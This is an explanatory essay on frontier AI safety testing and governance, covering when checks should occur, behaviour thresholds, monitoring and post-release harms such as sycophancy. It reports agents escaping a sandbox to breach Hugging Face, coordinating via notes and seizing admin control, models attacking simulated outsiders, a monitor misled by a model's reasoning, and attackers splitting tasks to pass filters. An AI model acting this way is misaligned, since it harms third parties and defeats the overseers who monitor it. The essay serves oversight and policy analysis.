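Developers have responded by reporting on behaviour as well as ability. Anthropic's system cards now include findings such as Fable 5's willingness to fix prices in a simulated business, which the model had earlier called unethical. Since the incidents, the company's pre-release tests have included an exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI had published nine misalignment reports by September 2026.

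Anthropic also writes longer documents, like its report on Opus 4.6, that argue a model is unlikely to sabotage the people it works for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) made the same argument for Mythos Preview in April. It set out specific ways the model could cause harm and then the evidence against them, including how Anthropic had monitored the training and how well the model could keep a secret. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside and criticized the section on automated research. For the hacking incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts and permission to hear confidential information from staff. This allows a deeper review than a few days before a launch, but it happens after the harm.

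Short deadlines also limit pre-release testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting staff use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use.

Loss of control, or misalignment, has meanwhile become a risk category in documents from all three companies and in the EU's Code.

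None of this amounts to a threshold for behaviour. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds still concern capability, the EU's Code sets none for behaviour, and Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. A bad alignment assessment would embarrass a developer and might persuade it to wait, but none of these commitments would oblige it to. After the July incident, Anthropic kept selling Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The company can reasonably defend this because it found that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the attack immediately. That defence rests on the safeguards, though, and the model's behaviour did not have to meet any standard.

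There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit yet. Results vary too much between simulations, and a developer could train a model to pass whichever test it faced. These objections apply mainly to treating a good result as proof of safety. A bad result is much more informative, just as success on a capability test proves more than failure. A developer could promise, for example, that if a model harms simulated outsiders in more than 5 percent of an outside tester's runs, it will not let the model work unsupervised until the rate comes down. Mythos 5, at 60 percent, would have failed. GPT-6 Astra would have failed too, though OpenAI could have objected that the model knew the outsiders were imaginary. The institute replies that the attacks were still outside the task it had set.

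The alternative is to assume that models will misbehave and build systems to catch them, which extends the capability-first argument to models that are already dangerous. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. This approach needs monitors that a model cannot mislead. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the software-library incident, the ones that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

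## Is public release the right moment for the check?

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers were checking their models too late. Eighteen months later, models attacked outsiders during hacking tests. Carmakers crash-test a design before they sell it because customers are most at risk. METR accepted that the same timing would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

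A test just before public release comes too late for some risks, because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it privately. Someone might steal the weights. An employee might misuse the model for ideological reasons while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model itself, working as an agent for the company's researchers, might pursue aims that nobody gave it by sabotaging their work or copying its weights to other computers. METR thought a model could start doing this even during training.

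Theft is the hardest of these dangers to undo. A company can end the risk from customers by taking a model off the market, and the risk from staff by forbidding them to use it. If it only stops training the model, the weights can still be stolen. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need tight security long before anyone uses their work, and METR wanted the same from developers whose models might automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

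### What a check at release still does

METR wanted companies to keep testing before release. It called such testing "likely a necessary measure" and credited it with preventing harms such as cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

The first argument for a check at release is that most outsiders who might misuse a model get their first chance when it goes on sale. Before launch, the only users of Tarn 3, the imaginary model from earlier, were employees whom Tarn had hired and could dismiss. After launch, outsiders made thousands of serious attempts at one kind of break-in every month.

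For a model with open weights, release is also the last moment when a check can change anything, since the developer can't recall the files. This matters more as open models catch up. On hacking tasks, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a developer holds back a closed model, a similar ability may therefore be free to download within a few months. Both open models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese regulators mainly check what a model will say.

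Outsiders can also see a release. A journalist who notices a new model on a company's website can ask where the safety report is, and a regulator can compare the dates. Nobody outside can see when staff began using the model, and a company could argue for months about whether ten engineers trying it out count as "internal deployment". Companies can also promise to delay a launch more easily, because the delay costs them sales but lets their research continue.

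These are good reasons to keep a check at release, but weaker reasons to have no earlier one. In July 2026, OpenAI provided the clearest example so far of what a check at release can miss.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible.

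Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done so during a safety test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its products to see the models' full ability, and had put the models in a "sandbox", an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet.

OpenAI later gave the dates in a technical report. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a flaw in software that the sandbox relied on. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercises, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of its systems, using flaws they discovered and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Among other things, they took four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had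 publicly disclosed the breach, and told Hugging Face the next day.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage. A rule that takes effect at release would never have applied to that model. When a model reaches a threshold, developers add protections mostly to the product, so OpenAI's most capable model was running with some of the company's weakest protections. OpenAI says the filters on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

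The breach also supports METR's suggestion that trouble can begin in training. In May, an agent in a training run received a task it couldn't finish without internet access, and tried to break out to get it. Other agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software service. At least once, OpenAI's training process rewarded a model for probing systems it should not have touched, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype. The model had therefore already practised this probing before anyone could have examined the finished version.

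OpenAI's staff received warnings before the breach. On June 27 a security tool flagged the agents' activity, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. By July 5 the agents had taken administrator control of the shared service and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

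No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The most serious run in UK AISI's own incident likewise involved an exercise whose instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which suggests that testers should check that a task is possible before they let a persistent model work on it unsupervised.

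Hugging Face's investigation showed a further problem with protections that come only with the product. Its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. The filters hindered the victim but not the attackers, who had none to deal with, though Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

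### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

OpenAI made its first announcement quickly, two days after noticing the activity, but Hugging Face had already published and was working out what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI published further details on July 28, including that the prototype was for internal use only. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

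OpenAI's main response came on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and it had designed the new network controls so that one broken component alone would not let a model out.

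OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI believes this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

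That is plausible, but OpenAI got an alert on June 27, and the staff let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may be the more valuable change, because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. It resembles a rule that treats a capability threshold as reached when testers cannot rule it out.

The changes were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays to research probably cost much more.

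METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when METR began reviewing its monitoring system. In August, OpenAI had said only that its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders learned how large the gap was because OpenAI let reviewers in, which no rule obliged it to do.

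The August announcement also shows that a capability threshold can govern work inside a company. When OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have Critical hacking abilities, it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools.

### Making the tests safer

After its own incident in late July, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of its exercises and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic also stopped and restarted some tests, adding a detector that can block escape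 attempts before they happen.

On October 12 AISI went further, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". METR had argued something close to this in 2025, but AISI is a government body whose main work had been testing models around their release. It proposed a mild remedy, which was to help the industry establish good practice that might later become formal technical standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

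It had little choice, since it tests by invitation and has no right to enter a training run. British ministers have more power. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, the government said it would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Yet the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system". Even if OpenAI had followed that advice fully in July, Hugging Face would have been no safer.

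### Moving the check earlier

Researchers, developers and officials have suggested several earlier points for a check. These points differ in how burdensome the check would be and in how easily anyone outside the company could confirm that it took place.

| Proposal | What it costs | Who could verify it | Rules that already touch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at set points in training | Computing, staff time and a secure place to test | Outside testers, if the developer lets them in early | The EU's Code, for models headed for the market |
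| Review before internal use | Delay to the company's own research | Outside reviewers and employees | California's SB 53, which makes large developers explain their process; company policies |
| Capability forecasts | Little, unless a forecast stops a training run | Anyone who has the forecast, but only once the model exists | The EU's Code, which asks when developers expect to reach a higher risk tier |
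| Reports on internal models | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Regulators and employees, in part | SB 53's regular summaries to the state; Anthropic's Risk Reports |

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the danger now starts before public release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted, arguing that a clever misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. Tests at set points might have shown OpenAI that its models were becoming more likely to probe their surroundings, in time to change the training.

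But a half-finished model may not yet show what it can do, so a reassuring test result at that stage is weak evidence about the finished model. Each hacking test with the safeguards off also gives a model another chance to escape its sandbox. The Hugging Face breach happened during a capability test, and if OpenAI had run the same test earlier in the same sandbox, the breach might just have happened sooner. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much cleverer than its builders.

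OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a stricter version in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. A written argument would give an outside reviewer something to challenge while the company could still stop the run. So far, OpenAI is proposing to write the guidelines, follow them and judge the result itself.

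A review before internal use takes fewer resources than continuous monitoring because it happens once. In 2025, METR asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely. Anthropic has tried something similar with its 24-hour alignment review, but the most worrying behaviour it saw in Mythos Preview appeared after the review. OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face during testing, when nobody at the company was using it for everyday work. A rule that took effect when staff started using a model might have missed that attack too, unless it counted tests as use. Continuous monitoring of every run with access to tools would not depend on how a rule defines use, so it is the better protection against a model that misbehaves, even if it takes 20 percent of the computing.

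Monitoring a model doesn't stop someone from stealing it, however. Strong security can, and so can delaying training until that security is ready, but the company would need to know in advance roughly how capable the model will be. METR asked developers to forecast this and to avoid building models that their protections could not handle. During the first wave of AI policy, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, went further. It called for governments to define systems that are too risky to build at all, and to require safety guarantees before work on the riskier ones began. One reason was that developers might deliberately create dangerous models to study them, as some virologists do with viruses.

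Forecasting isn't good enough yet to support a rule like that. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not predict its safety buffer with confidence, and in 2026 a model broke into UK AISI's hardest network much sooner than the institute's chief executive had expected. A government that banned training runs based on such forecasts would sometimes ban harmless ones and allow dangerous ones. But forecasts are easy to check once the model exists, so a regulator could ask each developer to file a prediction before a large training run and then compare it with the results. This would cost very little and, after a few generations of models, would show whose predictions were reliable.

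Reports on internal models also take little work, and existing law covers them better than it covers the other options. The quality of the summaries that SB 53 requires depends on what companies decide to include. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The European duties are weaker here, because the Code ties the developer's main report to the day a model goes on the market, so a prototype that is never marketed may never have one. California's approach could spread. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that how the state carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

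METR had a broader reason for wanting openness about unreleased models. If people know that a company's software can make perfectly realistic photographs of any scene, they can be suspicious of photographs. METR conceded that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of. It suggested that companies disclose their dangerous capabilities and their rules for handling them without disclosing everything. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to contradict a false report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) would give part of this work to a company's own auditors, who can see what outsiders can't but work for the company. It includes internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that precede release.

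Reports can also arrive too late. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that its agents had taken over the shared software service, a near miss that harmed nobody outside the company. If a law had required OpenAI to report it within 15 days, California's usual deadline for safety incidents, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the agents had ended their activity at Hugging Face.

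## Which harms appear only after release, and who watches for them?

Earlier testing might have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help people whom a model harms in ordinary use. Some of those harms build up over weeks of conversation, and others appear only when millions of people use similar models. In the best-documented case, however, OpenAI could have caught the problem before release but had no test for it.

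### The update that flattered people

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, describes a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

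A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the company's checks. Automated tests measured maths, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced staff also talked with the model, which they informally called a "vibe check". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered the model's answers about suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to a new version and an old one.

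OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-launch tests covered neither. It released the model based on the automated and A/B test results, despite the expert testers' unease.

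OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably pushed the model towards agreement, and the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also took users' approval in the A/B test as evidence that the training had worked, although approval is a poor way to detect a fault that users like.

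Staff spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was quick, but the fault was obvious and users were complaining about it. If the update had instead made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over six months, a weekend of monitoring would not have revealed it.

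OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. Before that, a model with such problems could pass as long as it stayed within the limits on dangerous capabilities. Those limits would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since there is no evidence that it made the model better at hacking or biology.

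### What the state lawsuits allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They describe some models' sycophancy as a way to keep people engaged and dependent, and accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

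The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, describes a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long conversations in which, it alleges, ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT about his weapon and about when the student union was busiest. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida also alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o before release, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer.

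OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. All the incidents in the suits may predate that version, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answer that it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

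The states still have to prove all this, and the deaths they describe don't show how many ChatGPT caused. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million people using it each week. Some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have steered others towards help. To estimate its overall effect, a researcher would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, and OpenAI holds most of the records. Consumer protection law deals with an easier question, whether the company told the truth about its product.

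### Is safety a property of a model?

Some critics question whether a developer can certify a model as safe at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, so testing the model alone can't show whether it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of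 false ones.

"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The essay recommends keeping red-teaming, but using it as an early warning of what attackers can now do, because the answer to whether someone can misuse a model "is always yes". It also recommends that outsiders lead the red-teaming, since a developer that finds its model is good for hacking, and can't fix that, has to admit this before selling it and so has a reason not to look very hard.

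The essay is narrower than its title because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they thought the argument applied less strongly to bias or accidents. They also allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen's reply that May, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), took a position fairly close to theirs. It argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

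Evidence from 2026 partly supports each view. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1. The exercises were the same, so the difference came from the models. But Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, pose different risks because of the filters and customer checks around them. Customer checks provide the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks.

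The phishing example is also weaker now that models work as agents. A model that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole crime in its context. An attacker can still hide it by giving each piece to a separate session, which is how Tarn's red-teamer got past the filters. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That is much harder to believe after Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries, now that open models trail the leading closed ones by only months.

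In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that safety engineers traditionally judge a system in context, for example a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. Work on frontier models instead looks at dangers that don't depend on a specific application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

### Testing the model, the user and the society

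*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues) had already proposed a way to combine the two approaches in October 2023. It divided evaluation into three layers, each adding context to the one before, and used misinformation as its running example.

| Layer | What testers study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts, in isolation | How often does the model state falsehoods? |
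| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe them? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Do people lose trust in news as a whole? |

Weidinger and colleagues considered capability tests critical but insufficient, because they show that a harm is possible without showing whether it happens. Most of the generative AI evaluations they knew of tested capabilities, few studied people or society, and they found none for video.

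All 13 worked at Google DeepMind, which nevertheless organised its first Frontier Safety Framework around capability levels seven months later. Other researchers have kept using the scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label training data, uses it to explain why testing a model alone isn't enough.

A medical experiment shows how much results can differ between the first two layers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. In one alarming case that Florida quotes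 in its complaint, two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models would easily have passed a test of medical knowledge. The failure came from what people left out of their questions and how they interpreted the answers, so testers could find it only by watching people use the models. Testers could do that before release with a trial of about a thousand volunteers, so harms of this sort appear after release mainly because developers don't pay for such a trial first.

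### Effects that no test of one model can show

Even a trial with volunteers would not reveal some effects on society. Suppose ten employers use software to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in ten. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers all use one model, and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. An employer that tested its own program would measure a 10 percent error rate in both cases. Weidinger and colleagues include this risk, called algorithmic monoculture, among the effects that emerge only at the level of the whole system.

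Political information is the best-studied case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI and several universities, tested how well 19 models could change the minds of nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a bigger model. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made and found that where training and instructions made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

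A developer could run that experiment before a release, and the finding about accuracy would be worth knowing. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, so the experiment can't show whether voters would choose to. It also can't show whether rival campaigns with similar chatbots would cancel each other out, or what happens to newspapers when readers ask a chatbot instead. Another UK AISI study from 2025 found that about 13 percent of eligible British voters had used conversational AI to inform their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. So the same technology can mislead or inform, depending on who sets up the chatbot and why.

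The evidence on emotional reliance is thinner. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a third of about 2,000 British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about one in 25 did so every day. Florida's complaint relies on a four-week MIT Media Lab study, which it summarises as finding that people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The summary is accurate, but the study is weak evidence that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different conversation topics, but not to different amounts of use, so the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

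Effects on employment are even harder to trace to a particular model. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Economists still disagree about how much of this AI caused. Any such effect depends on thousands of employers' decisions about many different models. Testing one of those models could show that it writes good code, but not whether a company will respond by hiring fewer programmers or by starting more projects.

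Concentration of power depends on market share, which testing a model doesn't measure. The states suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality in April 2025, the change reached hundreds of millions of people within two days. OpenAI didn't announce it beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, but people noticed. A company could also deliberately slant its chatbot's answers about a tax or a war slightly. The same slant would hardly matter in a chatbot with a thousand users, but a tester would get identical results from both.

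### Should the release test be wider?

Defenders of the narrow release test say that it should concentrate on harms that nobody can reverse, such as an epidemic. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering update in days, although if the states are right about the deaths, a rollback came too late for those families. Still, withdrawing a product can limit how many people it hurts, and a large catastrophe may leave no such chance.

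They can also point out that ordinary law already covers much of the rest. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over social media addiction among teenagers and committed to stronger protections for children. The states are now using similar laws against OpenAI. California's suit of November 16, reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), concerns the attack on Hugging Face rather than harm to ChatGPT's users, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* still invokes the state's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance.

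Ordinary law is slow, however. Most of the states that sued Meta did so in 2023 and waited almost three years for the settlement. A model released in 2023 is obsolete by now. A lawsuit also requires a victim who can show an injury and a company that caused it. A parent can sue over a child's death, but it is hard to see who could sue over a general loss of trust in news or over ten employers choosing the same software.

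The practical objection to a wider test is that it would dilute attention. Testers are already short of time, and testing for flattery would leave them fewer hours for biology. A long list of harms also makes it easier for a company to score well overall while failing on the one that matters most. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update. The episode was an early trial of leaving harms of influence to monitoring after release, although sycophancy isn't the same as political persuasion.

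The dilution argument is convincing for effects on society, which a longer release test wouldn't reveal anyway, but it is weaker for harms to individual users. A sycophancy test needs some scripted conversations and a person or another model to grade the replies. This is far cheaper than a biology trial, and OpenAI decided to add a sycophancy test. Karnofsky's advice to monitor harms that build up gradually and respond to them is a more careful argument for a narrow test, but it works only if someone does the monitoring.

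### What companies watch

Developers are best placed to see harms that appear after release, because they can read or automatically scan what people ask their models, as Anthropic does with the classifiers on its products, and can see which answers users dislike. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack that followed, while the model has to judge each request as it comes.

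Companies publish some of what they find. OpenAI and Microsoft reported in February 2024 on hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign it had detected two months earlier, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model it was working for a legitimate security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. A capability test could have shown that the model was able to hack, but Anthropic needed monitoring to learn who was using it to hack, how they had deceived it and which organisations needed a warning.

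These reports describe the cases that companies caught and chose to publish. They don't show how many cases the companies missed, and no outsider can audit how the companies decide what to publish. Laws in the EU and California also require developers to report certain serious incidents to officials, but a user's gradually growing dependence would rarely count as one.

Developers don't always test again when a product changes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year by the time one of them went wrong. Changing only the filters, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August 2026, can also alter a product without creating a new model to test. If a developer tests only at launch, its results become less reliable as the product changes.

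Monitoring gets less attention from researchers too. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the unsolved problems at each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. They left out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable, and said they might add them later. That was reasonable for a long paper, but the reply to Karnofsky's "watch and react" depends on monitoring.

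### How medicine does it

Drug regulators also require testing before release and expect it to miss some harms. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular side effect rules out only rates above one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer it. Governments therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. In 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors, and now patients, report suspected side effects.

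Tarn would face the same arithmetic with its chatbot. Suppose that an update raises the rate of mental-health crises among its users from 10 per 100,000 each week to 11. If Tarn had 500 million users, as ChatGPT did in 2025, the update would cause 5,000 extra crises a week. To detect such a difference in an A/B test, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect, Tarn would need this many users in each group:

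n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 comes from the error rates Tarn has chosen. Tarn would need to watch about 16 million people in each group for a week. No trial before release will be that large. Tarn could find the effect only among its actual users, and only if it counted crises as well as thumbs-up clicks.

| | Medicines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports of harm | A public regulator, from doctors, patients and manufacturers | Mostly the developer; regulators get serious incidents in some places |
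| Who can count the people exposed | Researchers, from prescriptions, insurance claims and health records | The developer, if it hosts the model |
| Changes after approval | The manufacturer needs permission for important ones | The developer can update at any time |
| Who can withdraw the product | The manufacturer or the regulator | The developer; the European Commission in the EU |

Medicine's system has serious faults. Doctors report only a fraction of side effects, and reports alone can't show that a drug caused an illness, just as the deaths in the state lawsuits can't show that ChatGPT caused them. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after one of its own trials showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But researchers had been able to debate Vioxx's safety for years using medical records that Merck didn't control,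 which included patients' prescriptions and heart attacks.

AI has no equivalent of those records. Outside researchers don't know how many people received a particular version of a chatbot, how long they used it, how many showed signs of distress or what happened to them. Florida cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, a tiny share of the total, and a study in which researchers posed as teenagers and recorded the replies. Such studies can show that a chatbot sometimes behaves badly, but not how often or toward whom. Lawsuits may reveal more, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, though usually years after the harm.

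A regulator could close much of this gap without reading anyone's conversations. Developers could publish counts, such as how many users each version had and how many conversations their own systems flagged for distress or misuse, and explain how they produced each figure. Narayanan and Kapoor called for transparency reports on misuse in 2024. More detailed data would raise privacy problems, since linking chat logs to health records would create an exceptionally sensitive file. Drug regulators let approved researchers analyze records that stay with the hospitals and insurers, and developers could host chat data in a similar way.

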